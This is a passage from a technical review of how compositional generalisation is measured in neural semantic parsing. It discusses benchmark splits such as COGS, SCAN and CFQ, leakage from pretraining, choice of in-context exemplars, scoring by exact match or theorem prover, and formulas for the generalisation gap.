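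Their 92.4% is better evidence than either argument. Small Transformers reached that score even though the training set still contained no subject with a prepositional phrase and was therefore unfair by the strict definition. The same experiment also supports a milder version of the complaint, because the original COGS data have so few kinds of noun phrase. Kim and Linzen had suggested that a higher score would require a stronger structural bias than Transformers have, but the low scores they reported on this type are not enough to show this.

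An addition to the training set can also expose the model to the structure being tested. Wu and others labelled participial phrases such as "painting the spaceship" in the same way as prepositional phrases in the logical form, which raised accuracy on the subject task from 0% to 82.7%. In effect, "painting" had become another preposition, so training now contained the tested structure with a new word in it. Moisio and colleagues repeated this with participial phrases in subjects only, and the model scored 81.8%, compared with 0.2% when those phrases had their own label.

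The two nesting types in COGS require variable names that never occur in training, because COGS names each variable after the position of its word in the sentence and these test sentences are longer. A model trained from scratch cannot learn those names. If it got everything else right, it would score about 19/21, or 90.5%, and the missing points would not measure its ability to combine known parts. *ReCOGS* attributes the very low scores on some COGS tasks mainly to redundant symbols in the answers and to the requirement that variable numbers match exactly.

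### More verbs, same test

The "jump" split of SCAN, on which Lake and Baroni's networks scored close to zero, seems free of such faults because every word and action in the test occurs in training. But a learner has only three other verbs from which to conclude that verbs are interchangeable.

Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, 2022) added invented commands to the training set, such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same grammar as "walk". They removed other examples so that the training set did not grow, left "jump" with its single example, and kept the test set the same. As the number of verbs rose, Transformers and recurrent networks trained from scratch improved until they scored close to 100%. With enough verbs, a Transformer did well when trained on as few as 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of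 the original number. With ten held-out verbs instead of one, and 100 ordinary verbs in training, the best model scored 94.5%.

The new verbs have to appear in a variety of commands. In one version of the training set, 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, 30% in ten, and 60% in one. Models struggled to generalise from this version even when it contained many verbs.

Patel and colleagues also looked at the embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. The embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as the number of verbs increased. This fits Lake and Baroni's finding that "jump" had no near neighbours in the original networks.

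Patel and colleagues found the same effect in reverse on COGS. Accuracy fell when they removed ordinary words from the training set while keeping its size and the 1,218-item test set fixed. The difference between lexical scores on SCAN and COGS is therefore at least partly due to a difference in vocabulary.

In a further experiment, Patel and colleagues changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout the original split, so that the input word was still rare but its output was common. A Transformer then scored close to 100%. If a split controls only the questions, the training answers may therefore still provide most of the evidence for the held-out combinations.

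Despite these results, the gap on the original split is still meaningful. It shows that the networks needed more evidence than three verbs provide, though not that they cannot learn the rule. People can learn a small artificial language like this from 14 examples, and Patel and colleagues accept that ordinary networks have a weaker tendency to generalise than architectures designed for the purpose.

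### Which combinations a simple learner can infer

Most of this evidence comes from trial and error with training sets. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) derive some of the limits mathematically for kernel models. A kernel model predicts the answer for a new input from that input's similarity to each training input. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share, so a red circle is more similar to a blue circle than to a blue square.

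They prove that such a model can only add up values. Each component contributes one, and so does each combination of components that occurred in training. For an input with components a and b, the output is

f(a, b) = f<sub>1</sub>(a) + f<sub>2</sub>(b) + f<sub>12</sub>(a, b)

if the pair occurred in training. For a new pair, the last term drops out and the model has only f<sub>1</sub>(a) + f<sub>2</sub>(b). It can learn any training set, because f<sub>12</sub> can store any answer, but it generalises correctly only if the right answer for new pairs is a sum.

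Whether a held-out combination is learnable depends on the learner as well as the training data. Suppose a model scores a pair by adding a value for the first item, f<sub>1</sub>, to a value for the second, f<sub>2</sub>. It can judge which item ranks higher by adding the first item's rank and subtracting the second's, but it can't always judge whether two items belong to the same group. For example, suppose A and B form one group, D and E form another, and the test pairs are AB, DE, AE and DB. The model's outputs for AB and DE add up to f<sub>1</sub>(A) + f<sub>2</sub>(B) + f<sub>1</sub>(D) + f<sub>2</sub>(E), and so do its outputs for AE and DB. If "same" is +1 and "different" is −1, the first total should be 2 and the second −2, which is impossible because the totals are equal. The training pairs may well be enough for a learner who knows that if A is in the same group as C, and C is in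 the same group as B, then A and B are in the same group.

Even when a sum would work, the split can lead the model to a different rule. In one of their tasks, each input has a context and two features. In context 1 the first feature decides the category, and in context 2 the second one does. The hardest split holds out every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. Three kinds of feature pair are left:

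| Feature 1 indicates | Feature 2 indicates | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | Category 1 | 1 | 1 | Training |
| Category 1 | Category 2 | 1 | 2 | Training |
| Category 2 | Category 2 | 2 | 2 | Training |
| Category 2 | Category 1 | 2 | 1 | Test |

A model that ignores the features and answers 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 2 is right on two thirds of the training items and wrong on every test item. Kernel models that relied on this shortcut and memorised the remaining items scored 0% on the test. On easier versions of the split, where the context predicts the answer less well, a much wider range of models generalised. Image-recognition networks also scored below chance on the hardest split and above chance on the easier ones.

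Partial memorisation causes a subtler error. If a model is trained to add two numbers using only pairs that contain a zero, the theory predicts that its answers to new pairs will be too small by a constant factor. In one worked example the factor is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so the model answers 4 when the correct sum is 6. An exact-match score would count every nonzero sum as a failure, although the model has largely learned to add.

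Lippl and Stachenfeld confirmed much of this in three kinds of image network but did not test language models. Kernel models also keep their representations fixed, whereas a language model's representations can change during training. The kernel theory is therefore more useful for spotting suspicious splits than for predicting a language model's score.

### Words the model already knows

COGS controls where certain words appear in training, so that "hedgehog" is never a grammatical object. This control works for a network trained from scratch, but T5's pretraining covered about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, which almost certainly included "hedgehog" as an object.

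Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compare this to a flawed version of the wug test. In the standard test, children hear about one "wug" and have to say what two of them are called. If the experimenter used "slug" instead, a child could answer by remembering having heard "slugs".

They removed the earlier exposure in two ways. First, they replaced each controlled word with an invented string, such as "bahufowu" or "dvalcxw", in both the sentences and the logical forms, and checked that none of the strings occurred in T5's pretraining text. But T5 still read each string as a series of familiar pieces. Second, they added a new token to T5's vocabulary for each controlled word, with an embedding that pretraining had never adjusted.

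They also built a second in-distribution test, which uses the controlled words in the same roles as in training. It shows whether a model has trouble with the new combination or with the word itself. The table gives accuracies for T5-Base, fine-tuned five times on each version.

| Controlled words | Original ID test | ID test with controlled words | Lexical types | All 21 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
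| Real English words | 99.8% | 97.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% |
| Invented strings (four kinds) | 99.8% | 70–78% | 74–80% | 64–69% |
| New embeddings, random start | 99.8% | 79.3% | 36.8% | 32.3% |
| New embeddings, started at the average of existing ones | 99.9% | 37.9% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Spare embeddings that pretraining never used | 99.9% | 40.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

The gap between the original ID test and the last column is 16.5 points with real words, 31 to 36 with invented strings and 67.5 with randomly initialised embeddings. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated how well pretrained models generalise, by 14 to 19 points based on the invented strings and by about 51 based on the randomly initialised embeddings.

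With all four kinds of invented string, T5 did slightly worse on the second ID test, which puts the strings in familiar roles, than on the lexical types, which require new combinations. The drop from 83% therefore came from difficulty with the strings themselves, not with putting them in new positions. Earlier exposure to the English words clearly helped T5, but it is much less clear whether having seen them in the tested roles helped too.

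With new embeddings, T5 had trouble with the combinations. When the embeddings started from random values, accuracy fell from 79.3% in familiar roles to 36.8% in new ones. It fell by more than 30 points in the other two versions. The models had learned every training sentence containing a controlled word perfectly, and about 97% of their answers to the lexical items contained at least one new token, so they could produce the tokens.

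But new embeddings may be an unfair test of a pretrained model. Kim and colleagues trained T5-Small, a smaller version, with different amounts of pretraining and used random new embeddings each time. It scored 74.9% on all 21 types without any pretraining and 27.9% after the full trillion tokens. A model with no pretraining has no well-established embeddings, so the fully pretrained model probably scored low because it had difficulty fitting new embeddings among the ones it had already learned. The 51 points are therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of leakage than as an estimate.

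Kim and colleagues describe the fall as a case in which more pretraining makes a model worse. In between, however, accuracy dropped to 51.6% after 50 million tokens, rose to 78.7% after 100 million and was 72.2% after a billion. The overall correlation between the amount of pretraining and accuracy is weak (−0.29, p = 0.07), and the fully pretrained model was also trained on a different collection of text.

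The first row of the table is also relevant to the dispute over COGS. Lexical types make up 18 of the 21, so T5's average on the three structural types must be about (21 × 83.3 − 18 × 96.3)/3, or 5%. It cannot have scored more than about 18% on subjects like "the cake on the table", although its pretraining data must have contained many sentences with such subjects. Jabbar and colleagues found that pretrained models handle this task easily, so the models or the notation of the answers presumably differed. A model that has seen a structure in English may still be unable to translate it into an unfamiliar notation.

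### Pretraining without English

If pretraining helped only by exposing models to the test words, pretraining on other material should not help. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) compared how models with different pretraining perform on SCAN and COGS. The first five rows of the table show versions of T5-Base, and the last two show a smaller translation model.

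| Pretraining | SCAN, "jump" split | SCAN, average of seven splits | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 43.3% | 32.3% |
| Mostly English web text | 93.6% | 65.2% | 83.3% |
| 101 languages, under 5% English | 9.7% | 56.1% | 83.4% |
| Mostly program code | 5.2% | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Protein sequences | 0.0% | 32.5% | 16.1% |
| None (translation model) | 2.9% | 59.4% | 62.7% |
| German-to-French translation | 62.7% | 70.6% | 83.4% |

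On COGS, the model pretrained only to translate German into French did as well as the one pretrained on English, so exposure to English words in the tested roles cannot fully explain the scores. All four models pretrained on language or code scored close to 83%, a little below the 85.7% a model would get by answering every lexical item correctly and every structural item incorrectly.

The results on the "jump" split are less clear. English pretraining raised accuracy by almost 94 points, while pretraining on many languages or on code added less than ten, so knowing the English verb seems to have mattered. But the translation model gained 60 points without any English.

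Pretraining may help by teaching general rules that carry over to new words. Patel and colleagues produced this effect on a small scale by training a Transformer first on a set of commands covering 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. The model scored close to 100% on "jump" when the second stage updated only the embeddings and the output layer, but it generalised very poorly when that stage updated every parameter.

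This could also reconcile the translation model's score with the results for invented strings. To a model trained on German and French, "hedgehog" and "cat" are equally foreign, so it is unlikely to treat them differently. When Kim and colleagues put "bahufowu" among ordinary English nouns, T5 had to learn that the unfamiliar string was also a noun. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Orhan concludes from the protein model that pretraining helps only if its material resembles the task in some way. The comparison is flawed because he had to give the protein model new embeddings for English text. Kim and colleagues later showed that new embeddings can badly impair a pretrained model, so the protein model's poor result may be due to the embeddings rather than the protein data.

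Orhan's results may also reflect another kind of leakage. German nouns serve as both subjects and objects, so a model's German training data contains the general pattern even if it doesn't contain the word "hedgehog". This is a serious problem if the claim is that the model learned the grammar from the benchmark's training set, but not if the claim is that it can apply familiar grammar to new words.

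### Checking current models

Leakage is harder to rule out now than it was for T5. Xu and colleagues point out that larger pretraining collections expose a model to more combinations. Kim and colleagues could search T5's pretraining text because it was public, but most leading developers do not publish theirs. Adding an embedding requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service do not have. SCAN and COGS have also been on the web for years, so a current model may have been trained on the test items and their answers.

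A test that excludes the tested combinations only from the fine-tuning data does not show that a model can use a word in a new role, since the pretraining data may already contain the word in that role. According to Kim and colleagues, such a test instead measures whether the model can adapt to a task in which certain words change their contexts, which is still useful to know.

Invented words remain the easiest control because they work in any prompt. T5's results show why they should also appear in the ID test. They control only for exposure to words, since the grammar is still familiar.

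Generating new rules gives stronger assurance that a model hasn't seen them before. In 2026 Xu and colleagues used a task in which a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. The first letter is A or B, the second C or D, the third E or F, and the fourth G or H. Each letter controls a different set of four cells, and changing the letter flips all four. If the cells are assigned at random, there are 16!/(4!)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 63 million ways to divide them among the letters and 2<sup>16</sup> ways to fill them. That gives about four trillion possible rules, so a model is very unlikely to have met a particular one. Xu and colleagues showed models all 16 strings with their grids and had them write the rule as a program, so no strings had to be held out.

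The same task would also work with a split, and it is simple enough that learnability is easy to check. Suppose the training examples are ACEG and BDFH. All eight letters occur, but the second grid is the first with every cell flipped, so a learner can't tell which cells belong to which letter. The answer for BCEG could be any of 1,820 grids, because any four of the 16 cells might flip. The four examples ACEG, BDEG, BCFG and ACEH are enough to work out which cells belong to each letter, if the learner knows what kind of rule to look for. The cells that flip in both the second and the third example belong to the first letter, those that flip only in the second belong to the second letter, and so on. The other 12 strings then make a fair test on new combinations.

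### A procedure for checking a split

1. List every word and symbol in the test questions and in the correct answers, and confirm that each one occurs in training. This would catch the missing variable names in COGS.
2. Write out the steps that lead to each test answer and look for the same steps in training. Where a step is missing, note whether training shows similar words or phrases in that position, and report those items separately.
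3. Look for other rules that fit the training data, beginning with rules that use only one part of the input. If such a rule does well in training and fails the test, the split may be measuring a shortcut.
4. Add more words or phrases of the tested type to the training set, without the tested combination and without making the set larger. If the gap shrinks sharply on the same test, the original training set was responsible for much of it.
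5. For a pretrained model, search the pretraining text for the tested combinations if it is public. Otherwise replace the controlled words with invented ones, and include an ID test that uses the invented words in familiar roles.
6. If the claim is that the model learned the rule from the examples it received, generate a new rule and check that those examples determine the answers.

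## Running the two tests and scoring the answers

After checking a split, experimenters can measure the gap by changing the model, the questions or the exemplars between the two tests. Whichever they change, something besides novelty could explain a difference in scores.

### One trained model, two test sets

COGS uses the simplest design. Kim and Linzen ran both tests on the same trained networks, so a difference in training cannot explain the gap. But the ID and generalisation sentences came from separate grammars, and nothing ensures they are equally hard.

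This matters most for the nesting types, whose answers have up to 480 symbols, while the longest answer in training has 153. Even on the ID test, the recurrent networks scored only 68% and the Transformer 13% on answers with more than 95 symbols. On deeper nesting of prepositional phrases, the best recurrent network scored 2% and the Transformer almost zero.

Both gaps exceed 90 points when measured against the whole ID test, but only about 66 points for the recurrent network and 13 for the Transformer when measured against the long ID sentences alone. The recurrent network probably had trouble with more than length. The Transformer did so badly on long ID answers that its result is weak evidence about nesting.

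### Two training sets, two test sets

The two CFQ tests differ in both their training data and their test questions. Keysers and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same, but the MCD algorithm does not control length, so in the MCD splits the training answers are on average 16% to 27% shorter than the test answers. In the random split, the lengths are almost equal.

Experimenters also have to decide which data to use for tuning settings such as the learning rate. Keysers and colleagues tuned on a random split and kept the same settings throughout. They argue that tuning on items like those in the compositional test would leak information about it. The result would then show only that an architecture can be made to generalise in one particular way.

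Tuning on ID data has a drawback too, because models that score equally well on it can differ widely in how well they generalise. Kim and Linzen stopped training when the error on ID development items stopped falling, and their Transformer averaged 35% on the generalisation set. In *ReCOGS*, a Transformer of similar design scored 81.3% on the same set after a fixed 300 passes through the training data. Both scored close to 100% on the ID test. The two networks also differed in size and other settings, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole 46-point gap.

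### The crossed design

In-context learning allows a better-balanced comparison, because experimenters can change the exemplars without training a new model. Hosseini and colleagues draw exemplars from either side of a split and questions from either side, which gives four conditions. Writing the source of the exemplars before the arrow and the source of the question after it, they calculate

ID = (Acc(Train → Train) + Acc(Test → Test)) / 2

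OOD = (Acc(Train → Test) + Acc(Test → Train)) / 2

Suppose that test-side questions are 20 points harder than training-side questions, and that exemplars from the opposite side cost the model 10 points. The four invented accuracies might be:

| Source of exemplars | Training-side questions | Test-side questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training side | 80% (ID) | 50% (compositional) |
| Test side | 70% (compositional) | 60% (ID) |

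Using only training-side exemplars would give a gap of 80 − 50 = 30 points, of which 20 come from the harder questions. Using only test-side exemplars would give a gap of 60 − 70 = −10 points. The crossed design gives an ID average of 70% and a compositional average of 60%, so it recovers the 10-point gap. Each set of questions and each set of exemplars counts once in each average, so a difference in difficulty cancels out.

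The cancellation is exact only if the effects add up in this way. If the model scored 0% on test-side questions with either kind of exemplar, the averages would be 40% and 35%, a gap of 5 points. But opposite-side exemplars would have lowered accuracy by 10 points on the questions the model could answer. A report should therefore give all four accuracies as well as the averages.

The design also needs a split that makes sense in both directions. Hosseini and colleagues used the template split of GeoQuery and the first MCD splits of SCAN and CFQ. A length split would be unsuitable, because the reversed condition would show the model long exemplars and then ask for short answers. Experimenters could use the same design with fine-tuning by training one model on each side of the split and holding out some items from each. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the similar study by Qiu and colleagues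 tested only the Train → Test condition.

### Covering the atoms

One GeoQuery exemplar is the question "how high is the highest point in m0", where m0 stands for a name. Its answer contains the symbols `elevation_1` and `loc_2`. A model that has not seen these symbols in the prompt might reasonably write `height` and `in` instead. Exact match would mark this answer wrong even if every part was in the right place, and the experimenter would mistake the model's ignorance of the symbols for a failure to combine the parts.

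To prevent this, Hosseini and colleagues list every word in the question and every symbol in its correct answer. They find the rarest item on the list that the prompt does not yet cover and add an exemplar that contains it. They repeat this until the prompt covers the whole list, then fill the remaining places with randomly chosen exemplars.

For most questions, one exemplar cannot cover all the required atoms. For Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a single exemplar covered 80.6% of the required atoms on GeoQuery in the in-distribution condition and 75.3% in the compositional condition. On CFQ, it covered 59.0% and 54.1% respectively. Part of any gap measured with one exemplar may therefore come from missing atoms. Five exemplars covered 99.9% in both conditions on GeoQuery, but on CFQ they covered 98.1% in the in-distribution condition and 95.8% in the compositional condition. Ten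 exemplars covered all the required atoms on every dataset.

This procedure uses the correct answer to choose the exemplars, which would be impossible in ordinary use. It helps the model in both conditions, so it is a bigger problem for the individual scores than for the gap between them.

### Similarity, diversity and complexity

Many different sets of exemplars can cover the atoms. *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the choice matters, using a test suite called CoFe built from COGS. Each of its 4,785 questions comes with ten exemplars that cover the question's words but never contain the tested combination. The table compares exemplars chosen at random within these limits with exemplars that also share as much sentence structure as possible with the question. The two prompted models, davinci and code-davinci-002,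 are large and made by OpenAI. GPT-2 Large is much smaller and was fine-tuned on the whole training set.

| Tested combination | davinci, words covered | davinci, similar structure | code-davinci-002, words covered | code-davinci-002, similar structure | GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in a new role | 69.4% | 97.5% | 92.2% | 99.8% | 93.6% |
| Verb in a new construction | 52.3% | 95.4% | 77.1% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
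| Modified phrase in a new role | 9.4% | 12.3% | 60.8% | 65.3% | 14.0% |
| Longer chain of clauses | 2.3% | 13.4% | 62.1% | 87.0% | 5.4% |
| Deeper nesting | 0.2% | 1.4% | 12.3% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 26.7% | 44.0% | 60.9% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

With random exemplars, davinci scores 15.5 points below the fine-tuned model on average, but with similar exemplars it scores 1.8 points above. Neither kind of prompt contains the tested combination, but the model has to generalise less far from similar exemplars than from random ones.

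An and colleagues also matched the exemplars to the question without using the correct answer. The average for code-davinci-002 fell only slightly, from 75.6% to 75.4%, so on this task an experimenter can choose good exemplars without knowing the answer.

Similar exemplars can be too repetitive. For "A girl in the house slept", the selection rule chose nine sentences about someone sleeping and one containing "a girl in the house". The correct answer is SLEEP ( IN ( GIRL , HOUSE ) , NONE , NONE ), but code-davinci-002 didn't attach "house" to "girl" and wrote SLEEP ( GIRL , IN ( NONE , HOUSE ) , NONE ). It answered correctly when the rule stopped rewarding structures that the prompt already contained. Across all questions with a modified phrase in a new role, the more varied exemplars raised its accuracy from 65.3% to 80.0%, but they barely changed its accuracy on longer chains or deeper nesting.

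An and colleagues measured an exemplar's complexity by how deeply its structure is nested. On the same type of question, code-davinci-002 scored 67.6% with simple exemplars and 56.9% with complex ones, even though both sets covered the same share of the question's structure. The order of the exemplars mattered much less, changing each model's average by at most 1.5 points.

Later work suggests that these effects extend beyond CoFe. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods which favour diverse exemplars are more likely to do well when the exemplars and the question come from different distributions. If so, using diverse exemplars in both conditions could narrow the gap by helping mainly in the compositional one. *Verb-ICL* (2026) compares ways of choosing which examples to annotate for later use in prompts. Choosing examples by their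 words and the context of each word worked better than choosing by words alone. The difference was larger on ATIS, where the answers are compositional logical forms, than on the other dataset in the comparison.

CoFe does not measure a gap, because all its questions test combinations missing from the prompt. Better exemplars might raise ID accuracy just as much as compositional accuracy.

The same limitation affects its result on invented words. An and colleagues replaced each word in the answers with random letters, so that "cat" became MXR instead of CAT, and left the questions in ordinary English. Accuracy fell sharply for all three models they tested. Structural accuracy, which scores only the brackets and commas, fell too. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", code-davinci-002 gave the correct answer with ordinary words but left out "in the house" with invented ones. They ran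 no ID test with the same symbols, so the symbols themselves may have caused the drop, as invented strings did for T5.

### Exact match

Most studies in this field score answers by exact match. This is simple and gives no credit for an answer that merely resembles the right one, but it also penalises differences that don't affect meaning. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, found that some models spaced their answers differently from the reference or could not produce a particular symbol. For "Zoe thought that a hippo cleaned", one model's answer was wrong only in its spacing. They therefore normalised the outputs to a standard form before comparing them with the references.

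Some trivial errors remain after this step. BART, a pretrained language model, added or dropped brackets on both the standard and the compositional splits of GeoQuery. If such errors cause a tenth of otherwise correct answers on each test to be marked wrong, true scores of 90% and 50% become 81% and 45%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 36.

Slips can also widen the gap if the compositional answers are longer. Suppose a model gets each symbol right 99% of the time on both tests, but the ID answers have 20 symbols and the compositional answers have 60. It will get 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 82% of the ID answers entirely right, but only 0.99<sup>60</sup> ≈ 55% of the compositional ones. Exact match would then show a 27-point gap, even though the model is equally reliable per symbol. Experimenters can check for this by comparing ID and compositional items with answers of the same length.

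The order of an answer's parts can also be irrelevant. For example, reordering the conditions in a CFQ query does not change its result. Hosseini and colleagues sorted the conditions alphabetically and removed duplicates. Logical formulas need more care because two formulas with the same meaning can have different variable names or nesting.

Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, scored answers with a theorem prover, a program that checks whether one formula follows from another. An answer counts as correct if it and the reference follow from each other. They also rewrote the training formulas in a standard form, with the quantifiers ("there exists an x") at the front and the variables numbered from 1. They used ordinary test sentences, so their results concern scoring and notation but not compositional gaps.

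The standard form raised T5-Base's exact-match accuracy from 32.2% to 67.4%. With that form, the theorem prover accepted 68.9% of the answers, so exact match was rejecting few correct ones. The score was 88.0% under a third method, which gives partial credit for overlapping pieces. This method gives 0.5 to an answer that makes the eater the thing eaten, and also to one that adds "high" to "jump". Partial credit can therefore hide the errors that a compositional test is meant to detect.

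### How notation made COGS tasks look impossible

A model can also fail because the required notation is hard to produce. Before *ReCOGS*, published models without hand-built grammars had scored about zero on sentences with subjects like "the cake on the table". Wu and others suspected that the notation was the cause and tested several changes to the training data and answers. The table shows average accuracies over 20 training runs.

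| Change | Tested combination | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write variables as "3" instead of "x _ 3" | Name seen as a subject, used as an object | 74.4% → 91.9% | 5.3% → 5.1% |
| The same | Name seen alone, used as an object | 62.4% → 81.1% | 21.9% → 18.1% |
| Move some objects to the front of the sentence | Modified phrase as a subject | 0.0% → 18.6% | 0.0% → 8.1% |
| Also add filler words ("um") | Modified phrase as a subject | 0.0% → 20.5% | 0.0% → 8.7% |
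| Add phrases like "painting the spaceship", with their own label | Modified phrase as a subject | 0.0% → 24.7% | 0.0% → 54.9% |

The change in the first two rows removes symbols that carry no information. In the original answers, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, does so only 4,279 times. Wu and others suggest that this imbalance biases a network towards writing "x" where a name belongs. Removing the "x" prefix raised the Transformer's accuracy by 17.5 points on one type of generalisation but by only 2.3 points over the whole generalisation set. The overall gap can therefore hide a large effect of notation on a single type.

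The changes in the next two rows address the position-based variable numbers. In training, phrases like "on the table" come late in the sentence, so the networks learned to use only high numbers with them, but a modified subject needs low ones. Moving an object to the front ("The box in the tent Emma was lended") supplies the low numbers without changing the sentence's meaning. However, this changes the training data as well as the notation, because modified phrases now also appear at the start of training sentences.

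Wu and others also joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered the variables. This gave the networks practice with long answers and high variable numbers but no deeper nesting. Accuracy on nested clauses rose well above the best published results. Much of the earlier failure had therefore come from length and numbering.

The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, includes most of these changes and replaces the position numbers with random ones. Its scoring rule ignores the order of the parts and accepts any consistent renaming of the variables. For example, "table(46) AND sturdy(46)" matches "table(1) AND sturdy(1)", but "table(46) AND sturdy(7)" does not, because 46 and 7 refer to different things.

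These changes did not close the gap, and ReCOGS was harder than COGS overall. The networks still scored close to 100% on the ID test, but on modified subjects the recurrent network averaged 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. Accuracy rose considerably when Wu and others restored the position numbers. The original numbering had apparently made some tasks artificially easy, because a network could copy positions from the sentence, and others almost impossible.

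Leaving out variables altogether can make the notation ambiguous. In one simplified notation, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra)), which could also mean that one zebra needs another to walk. Wu and others consider the high scores with that notation partly illusory. CoFe's notation has the same ambiguity. Its version of "The girl needed to cook" has GIRL in two places, with nothing to show that both are the same girl. Scores on CoFe are therefore not directly comparable with scores on COGS.

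A reviewer of *ReCOGS* worried that researchers might keep reformatting the answers until the scores improved. Wu and others replied that such experiments are informative as long as the meaning stays the same. A reasonable safeguard is to choose the notation before looking at the compositional scores, or to report the gap in more than one notation.

### Settings to report

Differences in how the model is run can change the measured gap, even between two studies that use the same split and scoring rule. A report should state at least the following settings and whether they were identical for both tests.

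| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full wording, including instructions and labels |
| Exemplars | Their number, source and order, and the rule for choosing them |
| Reasoning allowance | The effort setting or the limit on reasoning tokens |
| Tools | Any code execution, search or calls to other models, and the program that manages them |
| Output format | The notation, the maximum length and any normalisation |
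| Seeds | The number of runs and what varied between them |

Prompts can differ between datasets even within one study. Hosseini and colleagues began their CFQ prompt with "As a programmer, I can correctly translate any complicated question", but introduced the SCAN exemplars with a neutral sentence. This difference complicates a comparison between the two datasets, though it does not affect the gap on either one.

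The amount of reasoning allowed matters for current models, which can work through a problem before answering. Funakura and colleagues tested GPT-5 with five exemplars and its reasoning effort set to minimal, so its scores are weak evidence of what it could do with more reasoning.

A generalisation gap measured with a harness, the program that manages a model's context and tools, describes the model and harness together. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained the same base model with several harnesses. One harness let the model write code that split a long task into short pieces and passed each to a fresh model call. After training on short tasks, this system did about as well on much longer ones, while the model without a harness did not. Each call still received a familiar kind of piece, even though the whole task was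 new.

The word "seed" can refer to several sources of variation. Kim and Linzen used seeds to vary the networks' starting weights and the order of the training examples, and generalisation accuracy had a standard deviation of six to eight points. Hosseini and colleagues used five seeds to vary which questions they sampled. An and colleagues ran each condition once because of the cost, so their results do not show how much the scores would vary with another set of exemplars chosen by the same rule.

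## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

There are at least three ways to calculate a gap from two accuracies, and the same change to the model or the prompt can make the gap larger by one method and smaller by another.

### Three formulas

Let ID be the accuracy on the in-distribution test and OOD the accuracy on the compositional test, both written as fractions. Then

absolute gap = ID − OOD

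relative gap = (ID − OOD) / ID

log-odds gap = ln(ID / (1 − ID)) − ln(OOD / (1 − OOD))

The absolute gap is the number of extra mistakes the model makes per hundred questions when the combinations are new. It suits someone who plans to use the model and cares how often it will be wrong.

The relative gap, which Hosseini and colleagues use, is the share of ID accuracy that the model loses on new combinations. It is suited to measuring how much of a model's ability carries over to them. It doesn't show whether the model knew the parts of the questions it failed, because ID and compositional accuracy are usually measured on different questions. The compositionality gap addresses that problem.

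The log-odds gap is the difference between the log odds of a correct answer on the in-distribution test and on the compositional test. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. This measure is sensitive to small changes in accuracy near 0% and 100%. A two-point fall from 99% to 97% triples the error rate and gives a log-odds gap of 1.12, while a two-point fall from 50% to 48% gives a gap of 0.08.

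### An example from 2022

Qiu and colleagues tested Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model using in-context learning. The model is long out of date, but the results show clearly how the formulas can diverge. For each question, the researchers searched the training set for exemplars in several ways. One was BM25, a standard search method that matches words and gives rare ones more weight. Another chose the training examples whose answers shared the most compounds with the correct answer. Because this method relies on the correct answer, it gives a rough upper limit for in-context learning.

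| Dataset and compositional split | Exemplars chosen by | ID | Compositional | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | Question (BM25) | 77.1% | 58.8% | 18.3 | 24% | 0.86 |
| COGS | Correct answer | 91.0% | 69.0% | 22.0 | 24% | 1.51 |
| CFQ, MCD | Question (BM25) | 54.8% | 8.0% | 46.8 | 85% | 2.63 |
| CFQ, MCD | Correct answer | 74.6% | 21.7% | 52.9 | 71% | 2.36 |
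| GeoQuery, template | Question (BM25) | 86.8% | 73.6% | 13.2 | 15% | 0.86 |
| GeoQuery, template | Correct answer | 92.1% | 74.8% | 17.3 | 19% | 1.37 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | Question (BM25) | 86.8% | 66.4% | 20.4 | 24% | 1.20 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | Correct answer | 92.1% | 75.5% | 16.6 | 18% | 1.33 |
| GeoQuery, length | Question (BM25) | 86.8% | 52.7% | 34.1 | 39% | 1.78 |
| GeoQuery, length | Correct answer | 92.1% | 56.4% | 35.7 | 39% | 2.20 |
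| SMCalFlow-CS, cross-domain | Question (BM25) | 60.1% | 9.5% | 50.6 | 84% | 2.66 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, cross-domain | Correct answer | 85.6% | 43.5% | 42.1 | 49% | 2.04 |

On CFQ, the better exemplars widened the absolute gap from 46.8 to 52.9 points but narrowed the relative gap from 85% to 71%. The absolute gap grew because ID accuracy gained more points than compositional accuracy (19.8 against 13.7). The relative gap shrinks whenever compositional accuracy grows by the larger factor, and here it nearly tripled while ID accuracy rose by about a third.

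The measures disagree in a different way on the TMCD split of GeoQuery. The better exemplars reduced the absolute and relative gaps but increased the log-odds gap, because they removed 40% of the mistakes on the ID test and only 27% of those on the compositional test.

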